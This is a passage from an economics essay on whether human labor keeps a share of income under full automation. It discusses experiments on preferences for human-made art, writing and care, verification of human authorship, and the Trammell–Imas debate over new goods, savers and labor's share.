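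So people whose spending comes entirely from such payments have little leverage over the owners who fund them. Once the tax is in place, an owner does want their business, because a boycott would cost him his $40 profit. But threatening a boycott wouldn't persuade him to keep paying the tax, since he would be $60 better off if both the tax and the sales ended. Owners might support the payments for other reasons, including sympathy or fear of unrest. Income from shares that people already own is different, because nobody has to tax the seller to provide it, so he gains $40 when they spend $100 of it with him.

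An individual company may still want the government to give people money if other taxpayers cover most of the cost. Its gain is

gain = (share of the spending × profit margin − share of the tax) × total payments

Suppose the government pays out $100 billion, and a grocery chain receives 5% of the spending and pays 0.5% of the tax that funds it. With a profit margin of 40%, as in the example above, the chain earns $2 billion on the extra sales and pays $0.5 billion in tax, so it gains $1.5 billion. Companies already lobby to protect this kind of gain. American soft-drink makers, for example, have fought proposals to stop people from buying soda with food stamps, which the government funds mostly from other people's taxes.

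The grocery chain's gain comes from other owners. If owners pay all the tax and production costs 60 cents per dollar of sales, owners together lose $60 billion, even though some companies gain. A chip maker that sells to data centers would pay the tax but gain few sales, so it would have reason to lobby against the payments. An investor with shares in every company would lose overall and might tell the grocery chain's managers to stop supporting the payments. The public's best allies would therefore be companies that sell mostly to ordinary households and whose owners have little invested elsewhere. Those companies would have less money for lobbying if most growth came from firms that sold to rich owners and to one another.

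## Do buyers still prefer people when machines do the job as well?

If a few owners did most of the buying, other people could earn money from them only by providing something the owners would rather get from a person. Imas's prediction of a growing relational sector depends on that preference. He and Graelin Mandel tested it by having people bid real money on art prints. They told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI had been involved. They also varied whether the print was the only copy or one of 500.

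Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas thinks bidders saw the AI-made print as something anyone could reproduce later, even when the researchers said there was only one copy.

These percentages measure how much more people pay for exclusivity, not how much more they pay for human work. Imas told Patel that bidders valued the human-made print far more than the AI-made one when only one copy existed. But he also said that the number of copies did not affect the AI print's value, which conflicts with the 21%. He may have been describing a different version of the experiment, or rounding a small and uncertain effect down to zero. Imas's Chicago Booth page did not list the study among his papers in July 2026, so for now the figures rest on his own summaries.

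### Quality, labels and money

A reader might think less of a poem after learning that AI wrote it. The poem may be bad, or the news may have lowered her opinion of a good one. Either way, her reaction doesn't tell us what she would have paid for it. Researchers can measure quality by hiding who made a work, and the effect of a label by showing everyone the same work and changing only who they say made it. To measure willingness to pay, they have to ask people to give up money or time.

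Machine-made work often does well when researchers hide its source. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and ChatGPT imitations. The participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second group of 696 people rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, such as rhythm and beauty. Few participants were poetry experts, and the imitations may have been easier to understand than the originals.

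*Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes a similar confusion about pictures. People tended to think that a person had made the pictures they liked, whether or not one had. They may like a picture more when they believe a person made it, or they may assume that anything good is human work. The experiment didn't vary either belief, so it can't separate these explanations. It also didn't involve any purchases.

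The largest group of label experiments concerns creative writing. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, publishing their plans before they collected the data. Participants read poems or stories written by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some of them that a person was the author. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when people believed that AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. On a seven-point scale, that would turn a 5 into about a 4.7. The drop persisted when the researchers described the AI in more human terms or presented the text as a collaboration, and it seemed to come largely from a belief that AI writing is less authentic.

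*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that authorship labels had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed very short stories or would recommend them. The experiment had only 254 participants, about 85 per label, so it could easily have missed a 6% drop. But people typically guessed that a story with a human label had taken 148 minutes of work, far longer than one with an AI label. People who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more, even when they thought AI had written it.

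Most of these studies recruit people who have signed up to take online surveys and who may not react as the wider public would. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a sample designed to represent UK adults. Half the participants saw an article with an AI label, and the rest saw the same article without it. The label made the article seem less accurate, but its other effects were limited.

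People don't always pay less for work they rate lower. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story and told only some of them that AI had written it. Those who were told rated it more predictable and less authentic. But both groups were willing to give up the same amount of money and working time to finish the story, and they spent as long reading it. Perhaps people who had started the story wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it. An art print is different because the buyer owns it and hangs it on a wall, where its origin is part of what she shows visitors.

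Researchers also ask people to estimate what a work is worth, which is easier than getting them to pay for it. Columbia Business School's *When machines mimic, don't create* describes six such experiments, run between 2017 and 2023 with 2,965 participants. People put a higher value on art labeled as human-made when they could compare it with AI art, but they did not value the same piece more highly when nothing reminded them of AI. If that holds for real purchases, the spread of AI art could raise the price of human art by making the comparison unavoidable.

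Auctions may give better evidence of what buyers will pay. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a plan to auction artworks and mugs printed with poems in June and July 2026, telling bidders whether a person or AI made each picture or poem. The bids would show whether the preference for human work applies to mugs as well as art.

### Why the maker might matter

In *The Handmade Effect*, a marketing paper that predates generative AI, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer reported four studies in which people were more attracted to a product when they believed someone had made it by hand. Much of the effect came from a feeling that handmade products "contain love." Consistent with this, people said they were more likely to buy something handmade for a person they loved, but not for a more distant recipient.

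In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (2020), Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni reported that people want human work most when a purchase expresses something about them. In one experiment, they asked students to imagine getting a tattoo or having one removed, by a person or by a robot that would do it equally well. In others, they asked about the frame or the lenses of a pair of glasses, and about a poster of a skull that a doctor might use to decorate an office or to teach patients anatomy.

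| Choice | People asked | When the purchase is expressive | When it is mainly practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tattoo: getting one or removing one | 144 | 5.03 | 4.03 |
| Glasses: frame or lenses | 201 | 4.47 | 3.69 |
| Poster by a human or an algorithm: decoration or teaching | 322 | 2.08 | 1.05 |
| Poster by a painter or a robot: decoration or teaching | 402 | 2.32 | 1.01 |

The figures for tattoos and glasses are average answers on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 means no preference and higher numbers favor a person. The figures for posters show how much higher people rated their likelihood of choosing a poster, on a scale from 1 to 7, when they thought a human had made it. People cared about the maker roughly twice as much when the poster was for decoration. For lenses, they had no clear preference, but they leaned toward a doctor for tattoo removal, even though nobody would see the result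 as a statement about them.

Granulo and colleagues traced the preference mostly to a wish for something unique, since people expect robots to turn out identical products. That wish could be a weak basis for human jobs, because generative AI can make a different picture for every customer. But Imas and Mandel's bidders apparently treated even a single AI print as reproducible. These answers also don't account for price. Granulo and colleagues told the glasses shoppers that both versions would cost the same, but under full automation the human version would almost always cost more.

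Sellers can strengthen the preference for human work by introducing the maker. Fuchs, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) found in *The value of making producers personal* that firms can benefit from telling customers about the usually anonymous people who make their products. Under full automation, a potter might therefore have to tell customers about herself to sell her bowls.

### Comfort and medical advice

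Care matters more to Imas's argument than art does, because it employs far more people. Experiments on care find the same conflict between the quality of the work and how it is labeled. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak compared AI and human replies to participants who had described a difficult situation. The AI replies made participants feel more heard than the human ones, but participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

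Matan Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in 2025. People found AI-written replies more supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and concern. People who wanted that kind of emotional engagement also consistently chose a human over AI. Their choice is useful evidence of whom they wanted to talk to, but both options were free, so it doesn't show what they would pay to talk to a human.

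Labels also affect how people judge medical advice. Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people the same written advice, labeled as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, and were slightly less willing to follow it. This may reflect doubts about AI's accuracy rather than attachment to doctors. If so, this reason to prefer a doctor would disappear if machines built up a better record.

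When people compare answers without knowing which came from a machine, they have sometimes preferred the machine's here too. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to doctors' answers in about 79% of comparisons. But the doctors were volunteering on an internet forum, and their replies were much shorter than ChatGPT's. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues with 210 adults, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial supports using a chatbot instead of no treatment but doesn't show how it compares with a human therapist.

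In 2022, Koko, an online service where people give one another emotional support, let volunteers use AI to help write their messages. Its co-founder Rob Morris said that about 4,000 people received these messages and rated them more highly than messages written by people alone. But he said the messages stopped working once recipients learned how they had been written. Koko withdrew the feature. Morris reported this in social media posts rather than a published experiment, and people may have been angry partly because nobody had told them about the AI.

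### What people choose when they are not in a study

Spectators like to see what people can do even when machines play better, as in Susskind's example of chess. Computer programs have their own championships, but human tournaments attract most of the spectators and sponsors. Few jobs are like this, because people usually hire someone such as an accountant to get the work done, not to see how well a human can do it. Even chess supports only a small number of professional players.

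Starbucks's decision to hire more baristas is harder to interpret than the chess example. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. A barista has to write the notes, but a café run by robots could have the same seats. More staff could also have shortened the lines. Starbucks would have to vary the number of baristas while keeping everything else the same to find out how much customers will pay for human company.

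Machines have a better chance with recorded music, since listeners can't see who is playing. In 2025, the streaming company Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos asked 9,000 people in eight countries to listen to three songs and say which were entirely AI-generated. They reported that 97% failed to classify all three correctly. Someone guessing would usually fail too, but the result still suggests that most listeners can't reliably identify AI music by ear. That summer, a band called The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify before acknowledging on its page that AI had made the music.

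Deezer also said in November 2025 that about a third of the songs it received each day were fully AI-generated, but that these songs accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. It judged up to 70% of that listening to be fraudulent, with bots playing songs to collect royalties. These figures are weak evidence that listeners prefer human musicians, because most new songs by unknown human musicians also attract almost no listeners, and established artists have had years to build an audience. A fair comparison would be between new human and AI songs with similar promotion.

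AI displaced human work in one online market for images. Stanford GSB describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam of a marketplace that began to allow AI-generated art. The number of images for sale then rose sharply, while the number made by humans fell. Buyers had more choice, but many human artists lost out. People who need a picture for a brochure may not care who made it, so the study is weak evidence of how someone would choose a painting for her bedroom. Still, many artists rely on commercial images for income.

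AI companions are the strongest challenge to the idea that people will always want human company. In 2025, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. About a third of users found talking to it at least as satisfying as talking to their friends. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Most of the surveyed teenagers still spent more time with their friends, though, and many had probably just been curious. Companions are also cheap and available at any hour, so their popularity partly reflects convenience. Testing which people prefer would require offering them a choice between a companion and an equally patient and available human, which almost nobody has in practice.

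The same problem affects therapy. A person who talks to a chatbot because a therapist charges $150 an hour might still prefer the therapist, but that preference supports therapists' jobs only if customers are willing and able to pay for it.

### How buyers would know

If buyers can't tell human-made bowls from machine-made ones, sellers will be tempted to pass off machine-made bowls as human-made, and honest potters may suffer even if every buyer prefers their work. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars as his example.

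Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a bowl if they were certain a person had made it and $40 if they knew a machine had. If a fraction q of the bowls sold as handmade really are, and buyers can't tell which, they will pay on average

price = $40 + $60 × q

A potter needs $80 a bowl to cover her materials and time. She can carry on if three-quarters of the bowls sold as handmade are genuine, because the price is then $85, but she has to stop if only half are, because it drops to $70. Each potter who leaves makes the remaining bowls less likely to be genuine, so the price falls further, until no handmade bowls are left and buyers pay $40. Fraud is profitable throughout. If a machine-made bowl costs $10 to produce, selling it honestly earns $30, while selling it as handmade for $85 earns $75.

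A reliable certificate could prevent this. If an inspector charged $10 per bowl to confirm that a potter made it, the potter could sell the bowl for $100 and still have $90 left. Makridis likewise argues in *Creative work in the age of generative AI* that credible proof of origin will matter economically for artists if audiences value human work.

The art market has sustained such a premium, at considerable expense. In *Artificial Authenticity*, Adler (2023) asks why collectors spend vast sums on originals when anyone can download or 3D-print an identical copy. Her answer starts from the market's sharp distinction between real and fake, which dealers, experts and records of past owners help to maintain, though imperfectly. The Knoedler gallery in New York sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of forged paintings before it closed in 2011. A person had painted the forgeries, so buyers evidently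 cared which human had done the work, not only whether one had. The market for expensive paintings survived, but few buyers of a $30 print would pay an expert to examine it.

Current schemes for certifying cheaper goods as human-made mostly depend on trust. In 2025, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. An author can use it after declaring that a person wrote the text, though minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling, are allowed. The Guild registers the mark and can take legal action against misuse, but it cannot observe how a book is written. People may be reluctant to admit that they used AI, which Imas and Y. Ling have studied. The same year, the American radio company iHeartMedia began calling its stations "guaranteed human" and promised not to use AI-generated presenters. Its promise carries more weight than an unknown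 seller's because a large company stands to lose listeners if it is caught lying.

Technical records work better for photographs than for books. Several camera makers support Content Credentials, a system in which the camera attaches a signed record of when and how it took a picture. But in 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it sign an image it had not taken. Even a genuine photograph of a page doesn't show who wrote the words on it.

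Governments have mainly tried the opposite approach, labeling machine work. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-generated content, but its rule about text applies to writing meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, so it would not normally cover a romance novel. *Beauty Is Human* points out that labels could prevent mistakes as well as deception, because without them people credit human artists with the pictures they like most, including pictures by machines. But a dishonest seller can leave off a label, and buyers may then take its absence as proof that a person made the work.

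Verification can also help AI-designed goods compete. *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs* describes experiments in which tourists thought AI-designed souvenirs less authentic than human-designed ones, but were more willing to buy the AI-designed ones when the seller offered verification or sold them for a limited time. So certificates may not preserve all of the human premium.

Work that people do in person is much easier to verify. A patient can see that a nurse is holding her hand, and a concertgoer can see the violinist. But a person's presence doesn't prove that the person is doing the work. In 1990, the organizers of the Grammy Awards took back a prize from the pop duo Milli Vanilli after it emerged that other people had sung on their album. A therapist could now do something similar by reading out replies from a chatbot. Chess organizers already have to guard against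 secret help. In 2019, a photograph showed the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and the international chess federation later banned him for six years. Organizers can search players at the door, but patients can't easily check whether their therapists are getting help.

### Whether the preference will last

Some of the dislike of AI work may be due to unfamiliarity. If so, people who grow up with AI music and AI doctors will care less about the difference, and experiments that showed a penalty in 2023 will show a smaller one if repeated in 2033. Todasco and Cesare's results offer some support, since people with a more positive attitude to AI were more willing to recommend stories with an AI label. Medicine seems especially likely to change, and patients might come to treat "AI" as a mark of quality, just as travelers learned to trust autopilots.

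Imas expects buyers to keep preferring people, at least in the arts. In *Someday we will all be artists* he describes discovering the band Geese and reading everything he could find about its members, which changed how he heard the songs. He thinks listeners want a relationship with the artist and that fans would not pay $6,500 to see an AI perform an album as good as one of Taylor Swift's. He compares AI to photography, which replaced painting as the way to record what people and places looked like. Many portrait painters lost their clients, but painters turned to things a camera couldn't do, and Imas believes more people now make a living from art than ever before.

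The comparison with photography partly supports both forecasts. People still cared about painters but stopped hiring them for the portraits that had provided much of their income. A reader of Imas's essay argued that photography automated only one task, whereas AI can draft, revise and imitate a style. The reader expected that far more people would make art and fewer would win lasting recognition, because audiences would need some way to decide whose story to trust.

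Experiments so far can't settle which forecast is right. Raj, Berg and Seamans collected their data over only 15 months, ending in June 2024, and Michigan Ross calls it an open question whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes more common. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki et al., 2025) found that just seeing pictures attributed to AI may not be enough to change people's attitudes. Those who enjoyed the pictures were more accepting of AI as an artist, but they may have been so from the start.

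The reasons for valuing human work may respond differently as people get used to machines. A patient's distrust of an unproven machine should fade if the machine proves reliable. Admiration for effort might not change in the same way, since the better people understand AI, the more certain they are that it wrote a story in seconds. A gift that expresses love could keep its meaning as long as people think machines can't love anyone. The last two reasons seem more durable to me, but they apply more naturally to scarves and novels than to processing insurance claims or reading X-rays.

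Imas wants data, currently missing, on how much customers would pay to keep a person doing each task. The data would also need to show how quickly customers would give up the human version as its price rose. He suggests conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between versions of a service that differ in price and in the tasks a person performs.

Suppose patients would pay $100 for a fully automated consultation and $130 for one in which a doctor spends ten minutes explaining the result. The clinic will keep the doctor as long as those ten minutes cost less than $30, so she can earn up to $180 an hour. If patients would pay only $1 extra, she can earn at most $6 an hour, even if they sincerely say they prefer her. None of the experiments on medical advice or emotional support measured how much extra people would pay for a human. Even good figures would describe today's patients,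 most of whom have never been able to choose a machine that is better than their doctor.

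## Will spending on people keep pace with spending on everything else?

Even if patients pay extra to keep their human doctors, doctors' share of the economy's income depends on what else people buy. If total income rises a hundredfold and spending on doctors rises tenfold, doctors receive ten times as much money but only a tenth of their former share. Trammell expects something like this to happen to human work as a whole. In the Forethought essay, he argues that buyers probably won't spend nearly everything on people, though he shows how they might if they had enough machine-made goods. He thinks the preference for people will slow the fall in the labor share without stopping it. He makes no firm prediction about wages, which he thinks could rise or could fall to zero.

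### Other things that stay scarce

People do well in Trammell's first example because human work is the only thing that doesn't become more plentiful. But nobody can make more natural beaches or ancient artifacts either, and a city has room for only so many private flight paths. A company with a patent can keep its product scarce, and a new invention stays scarce until factories can mass-produce it. A buyer who becomes ten times richer may bid up the price of a beach house as well as a violinist's time, so some of the money that could have gone to the violinist goes to a landowner.

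Trammell notes that mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%. On these figures, natural resources are at least as likely as performers to dominate a future economy. The comparison would be very different if it included nurses and teachers, whom Imas counts as part of the relational sector.

Some machine-made goods could also keep their share of spending because buyers want more of them than their rivals have. Trammell calls these contest goods and includes weapons, hacking, marketing and legal services among them. In a lawsuit, each side might buy 100 hours of work from AI lawyers. If the work gets cheaper and each side buys 200 hours, neither gains an advantage. Buying 10% more than the other side is still worth as much as before, but it now takes 20 extra hours instead of 10, so each extra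 hour is worth half as much. Twice the hours at half the price cost the same, so legal services keep their share of spending.

Contests like this would prevent the labor share from approaching 100%, but they would not push it to zero. Legal spending might even shrink as a share of income, because once both sides have made every good argument, the outcome depends on the evidence. Military spending, however, could absorb a growing share of income indefinitely if the larger force almost always wins. One extra drone could then be decisive whether each army has a thousand drones or a million, so adding drones would not make each one less valuable. Trammell doesn't estimate how likely this is, and rival governments can sometimes agree to limit an arms race.

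### The time that people take up

Human company also takes time, and rich people have no more hours in a day than anyone else. Trammell represents this with a second formula for a buyer's satisfaction:

u = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of her time that the buyer spends on a human-intrinsic good, K is the quantity of machine-made goods she has, and N is their quality. All her time with people would give her 1 unit of satisfaction. All her time with machine-made goods would give her N(1 − e^−K), which approaches N as she gets more of them. If she moves a little time from machines to people, her satisfaction changes at the rate

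1 − N(1 − e^−K)

Once N(1 − e^−K) exceeds 1, this rate is negative, so any time she spends with people makes her worse off. That never happens if N is 0.9. It happens when K passes about 0.69 if N is 2, and about 0.11 if N is 10.

This calculation doesn't depend on the price of human work. Trammell's example is a choice between Waymo, whose taxis drive themselves, and Uber, whose cars usually have human drivers. Someone who finds the Waymo more pleasant wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free, because she would be giving up a better half hour for a worse one. Trammell says the same of other things that, like time, people can't easily get more of, such as appetite and room in the house. A meal by a human cook takes the place of one that a machine might have made healthier and tastier.

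A reader of the Forethought essay objected that taxis are a poor comparison because people value many human services for the person providing them. In the reader's view, a robot-led workshop on intimacy would be something else altogether, rather than a slightly worse workshop. This is a good reply to the claim that machines will imitate every human service, but it doesn't fully answer Trammell. A machine-made experience could replace the workshop without resembling it, if people would rather spend the evening that way.

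The formula exaggerates the effect by treating every hour of company as equally valuable. If someone valued her first hour with other people each day much more than her fifth, she would keep some time for them even when machines were better entertainment on average. But she might spend that hour with friends instead of paying for company. People without jobs would have more free time for one another, which would be good for them but would not raise the labor share.

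Some human work takes up little of the buyer's time. A tailor can spend 40 hours on a coat that takes no longer to put on than any other, and a concert can include a song that took years to write, an example Trammell acknowledges. He doubts that many buyers would see a human touch in a product to which a person adds something trivial, such as a single stitch in a machine-made sweater.

### New things to buy

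Trammell's main argument is that people may never have enough machine-made goods, because inventors can keep creating new kinds. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that herders are getting better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, while singers take as long as ever to perform a song. People can use only so many horses, so the economists predict that Mongolians will eventually spend all their money on singers. A thousand years later, Mongolians still spend almost none of their money on singers. They buy goods like cars and smartphones instead, which no number of horses could have replaced.

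Coca-Cola shows how this can happen within one industry. Original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as companies invented other sodas. The more people were willing to pay for Coke, the more a company could earn by inventing a soda that some of them liked as much. If 7Up had been the only alternative and its makers had kept producing more, each additional bottle would eventually have been worth very little, and most of the money spent on soda would have gone to Coke. But producing that much 7Up would not have been profitable.

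Coca-Cola was in a stronger position than workers would be, because it could limit how much Coke it sold. Trammell compares this to a union of all workers that restricted the supply of labor to maximize total wages. Many people also preferred Coke to any other drink and kept buying it, but its share still fell as they spent more on other drinks.

To add new goods to his first example, Trammell lets the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide, N, increase:

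u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

L is again the quantity of human work. One more machine-made good is now worth e^−K/N, so by the same method as before

labor share = L × e^−L / (L × e^−L + K × e^−K/N)

Now hold L at 1 and let N grow in step with K, so that K/N is always 1. Every exponential in the formula becomes e^−1 and cancels, which leaves

labor share = 1 / (1 + K)

The table compares this with what happens when nobody invents anything new and N stays at 1.

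| Machine-made goods (K) | Labor share if N stays at 1 | Labor share if N grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 10% |
| 99 | Almost 100% | 1% |

The optimistic result depends on the ceiling on satisfaction from machine-made goods staying fixed. In both columns, one more unit of human work is always worth 0.37 to buyers. If the ceiling rises as fast as the quantity of machine-made goods, one more of those goods also stays worth 0.37. Human work and machine-made goods then sell for the same price per unit, and when K is 99 there are 99 times as many machine-made goods as units of human work.

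New goods don't have to arrive quite that fast for the labor share to fall. In a fuller version, machines also do the research, and their owners receive the income from it. The labor share then depends on how much satisfaction people gain each time the number of machines doubles. If each doubling adds more than the last, the share falls toward zero. If each adds the same amount, it levels off, and if each adds less than the last, it can recover. Trammell expects machines to keep inventing enough to prevent a recovery, partly because they could explore far more possible products than people ever have.

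Research could absorb much of the money. American spending on research and development has risen from less than 1% of GDP before 1950 to 3.5% today. If good ideas get harder to find, it may be worth devoting a growing share of machines to looking for them. People could also invent new human-intrinsic goods, such as new sports or kinds of performance, but Trammell thinks the limits of the human body and mind leave much less room for new goods of this kind than for new machine-made ones. He seems right about the number of possible products, but people may care more about a few new sports than about a million new gadgets.

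### Imas's reply

Imas answered that he and Trammell were asking different questions. Trammell asks what fraction of all income will go to workers in the long run, while Imas asks where people in rich countries will spend and work as commodities get cheaper. For example, workers might at first receive $60 of an economy's $100 in income, with three in ten of them working in the relational sector. After automation, they might receive $100 of $1,000, with nine in ten working in that sector. Both would then be right, because jobs would have moved to the relational sector while the labor share fell from 60% to 10%.

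Trammell pointed out in the comments on Imas's essay that Imas also expects labor to keep a substantial share of income, a point on which they disagree. Imas conceded that he had overstated the difference between their questions, and said the dispute was over whether new machine-made goods would outweigh the shift toward human services.

They disagreed most sharply over what the spending habits of the rich show. Imas thinks today's billionaires are informative because they can already buy almost anything a factory makes, yet still pay for handmade clothes and private chefs. He sees the decline of artisans during industrialization as only one stage, when most people had little money and so bought the cheap factory version. He thinks demand could return to things made by people once commodities are cheap enough.

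Trammell replied that rich people in every period have spent more than others on human services because nobody had yet invented the machine-made goods they would have preferred. A medieval lord might have paid musicians to play at dinner. An office worker today is richer than the lord in many ways, but she listens to recordings and spends a smaller share of her income on performers. Middle-class people in the future could likewise be richer than today's billionaires and spend a smaller share of their money on human services than those billionaires do. Trammell is right that comparing rich and poor households at one time can't show how people will spend after many new inventions.

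Imas has a stronger reply about which jobs count as relational. He argued that we can infer little about nurses, teachers or waiters from the tiny share of income that goes to performers. Trammell accepted that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen a great deal and could keep rising. But this history has the same weakness as the evidence from structural change, because machines could rarely have done the work.

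### Why labor's share has not collapsed before

The Mongolian example leaves out workers' overall share of spending. Singers never received most of people's money, but workers in general kept receiving a large part of it, even as new goods replaced almost everything people used to buy. Patel said the share had been roughly 60% for hundreds of years, although estimates for Europe before 1850 vary widely. The Noahpinion post *Roundup 86 unintended consequences* calls the recent fall in the American labor share one of the economy's most disturbing trends. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting might explain the fall, and mentioned a paper that found none when the accounting stayed the same.

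Trammell thinks the labor share has stayed stable because people have always had to help make the new goods. Car factories needed workers even though buyers didn't care who built the cars. He told Patel that if one counts all the work along the supply chain, capital receives only about half of what Americans spend on computers and other electronics. Full automation would remove the workers from the whole chain. So the long stability of the labor share is good evidence that new inventions don't always hurt workers, but it provides little evidence about inventions that need no workers.

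In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that human work could disappear completely. For that to happen, no dollar that anyone spent could reach a worker at any point in a supply chain. New machine-made goods would have to draw spending away from elder care, surgery, live music and every other human service at once. Albrecht points out that workers receive 67% of the value added in the American industries that use the most software, compared with 55% in those that use the least. But these industries still need people to write and manage the software, so we can't tell from them what would happen if they no longer did.

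Albrecht also offers a minimum. If AI takes over 85% of spending completely, and human work receives at least 30% of the other 15%, then

labor share ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%

He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the two percentages he chose. If new goods reduced the 15% to 5%, the minimum would be 1.5%. Trammell also says that a stable labor share below 5% would have little effect on who had influence over the future. Albrecht argues more convincingly that if the economy grew enough, workers could still earn more than they do now, like the doctors with a tenth of their former share.

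In an earlier essay, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Albrecht argues that capital's share could rise a long way and then stop. The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that capital tends to take a growing share of income. Investors add machines only while the return, after the machines' loss of value, exceeds what they require to postpone spending, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. A $100,000 robot that earns $30,000 a year returns 20% if it loses 10% of its value each year. If better robots raise that loss to 26%, the return falls to 4%. Rapid progress could therefore discourage investment, and Albrecht thinks the capital share might settle at 60% or 70%.

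This is a useful warning against assuming that a rising share must reach 100%. But when better models make a robot less valuable, its owner can replace it with one that does more for the same money. Owners could spend the same amount on replacements each year and still get far more work from their machines.

### Owners who would rather save

The argument so far leaves out differences in buyers' tastes. An owner who spends heavily on singers and chefs has less to invest than one who spends almost nothing on them. Patel argued that the people, firms or AI systems that reinvest the most would eventually hold most of the wealth, so their wishes would determine what the economy produced. These owners might have little interest in human services.

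Take two owners who each start with $1 billion and earn 10% a year. One spends 6% of her fortune each year, all of it on people. The other spends 1% of his, all of it on machine-made goods, and reinvests the rest.

| Year | Her fortune | His fortune | Yearly spending on people | Share of their joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $60 million | 30% |
| 50 | $7.1 billion | $74 billion | $430 million | 5% |
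| 100 | $51 billion | $5,500 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% |

A consumer continues to want human services, and after a century she pays the people she hires fifty times as much. Their share of total income still collapses because nearly all income belongs to someone else.

Trammell told Patel that liking human services would not by itself make someone fall behind in wealth. Two owners who tired of machine-made goods equally quickly would have similar reasons to save, even if only one also enjoyed concerts. The owner who came out ahead would be one who always wanted more capital, perhaps to explore the universe or live for thousands of years. In principle, even one such person could keep buying machines from everyone else until he owned most of them.

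One objection is that ambitious savers have always existed and haven't taken over the economy. Trammell thinks this is because their fortunes get broken up. Owners die, their heirs squander the money, or their foundations give it away. Patel added that families used to struggle to grow a fortune as fast as the economy, because a few companies produced most of the growth and were easy to miss. Index funds, which buy shares in many companies, have made it easier to keep up. Fortunes might last if owners lived much longer, or could leave their money to a trust that faithfully kept reinvesting it. Governments could still break up these fortunes through taxes.

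Imas gave two replies. The first is that natural selection could strengthen the preference for people, because someone who insists on human company seems more likely to find a partner and have children than someone who is happy with an AI. He admitted that this assumes people go on reproducing as they do now. Even then, the change would take many generations, while investments grow every year. And if savers held nearly all the wealth, the rest of the population could become fonder of human nurses without being able to afford them.

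Imas gave no such defense for AI systems, saying he saw no reason to think that a fully autonomous one with interests of its own would prefer to deal with humans. Its preferences would matter only if it controlled wealth. But even a company run by AI for human shareholders might reinvest everything if that helped it outgrow its competitors.

His second reply, which he also gave about demand collapse, is that rich people will save less and spend more if investments pay badly. He noted that people have become far richer since 1820 and invest much more, yet labor's share has stayed high. Patel answered that investment used to pay workers too, because people had to build the factories. Under full automation, machines would build them, and money could reach people only through consumption.

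Falling returns would help workers only if the biggest savers responded by spending more. In the example, a return of 7% instead of 10% slows the growth of both fortunes, but the saver still pulls ahead about as fast because he still spends 1% of his wealth and she still spends 6%. Imas thinks most rich people would spend more, since they usually want wealth for the comfort and admiration it brings, and industrialists have often ended up building libraries. But he agreed that someone who wanted wealth for its own sake would behave as Patel feared, and said he had "nothing to say" about the possibility that a few such people could come to dominate.

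### Who would receive the money

Even a sizable labor share could go mostly to the few top entertainers Trammell describes. In an economy with 100 million workers and $300 trillion of annual income, a 10% labor share would be $30 trillion, or $300,000 per worker if divided equally. But if 10,000 stars received nine-tenths of it, they would average $2.7 billion each, and everyone else would average about $30,000.

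Trammell compares this to what happened to horses. People still breed racehorses, but far fewer than the horses they once kept for transportation. Wages might similarly hold up for exceptional musicians and fall for almost everyone else. Fans don't need many singers, because recordings and broadcasts let one singer reach millions of listeners, whereas a nurse can comfort only one patient at a time. One of Trammell's readers doubted that so few workers would do well, and expected parents to keep wanting human teachers and coaches for their children. If the reader is right, spending on people would reach many more workers.

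The number of jobs would also depend on how many people could afford to hire someone. If 10,000 owners had nearly all the money, and each wanted ten people in attendance for all 16 waking hours, they would need 1.6 million hours of work a day, or 200,000 eight-hour jobs. Cooks and tailors working out of sight would add to the total, but even a hundred times as many jobs would employ only a fifth of the 100 million workers. If ordinary families also had money from shares or public payments, they could hire teachers and nurses too, and far more people could find work.

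## Does status need human onlookers?

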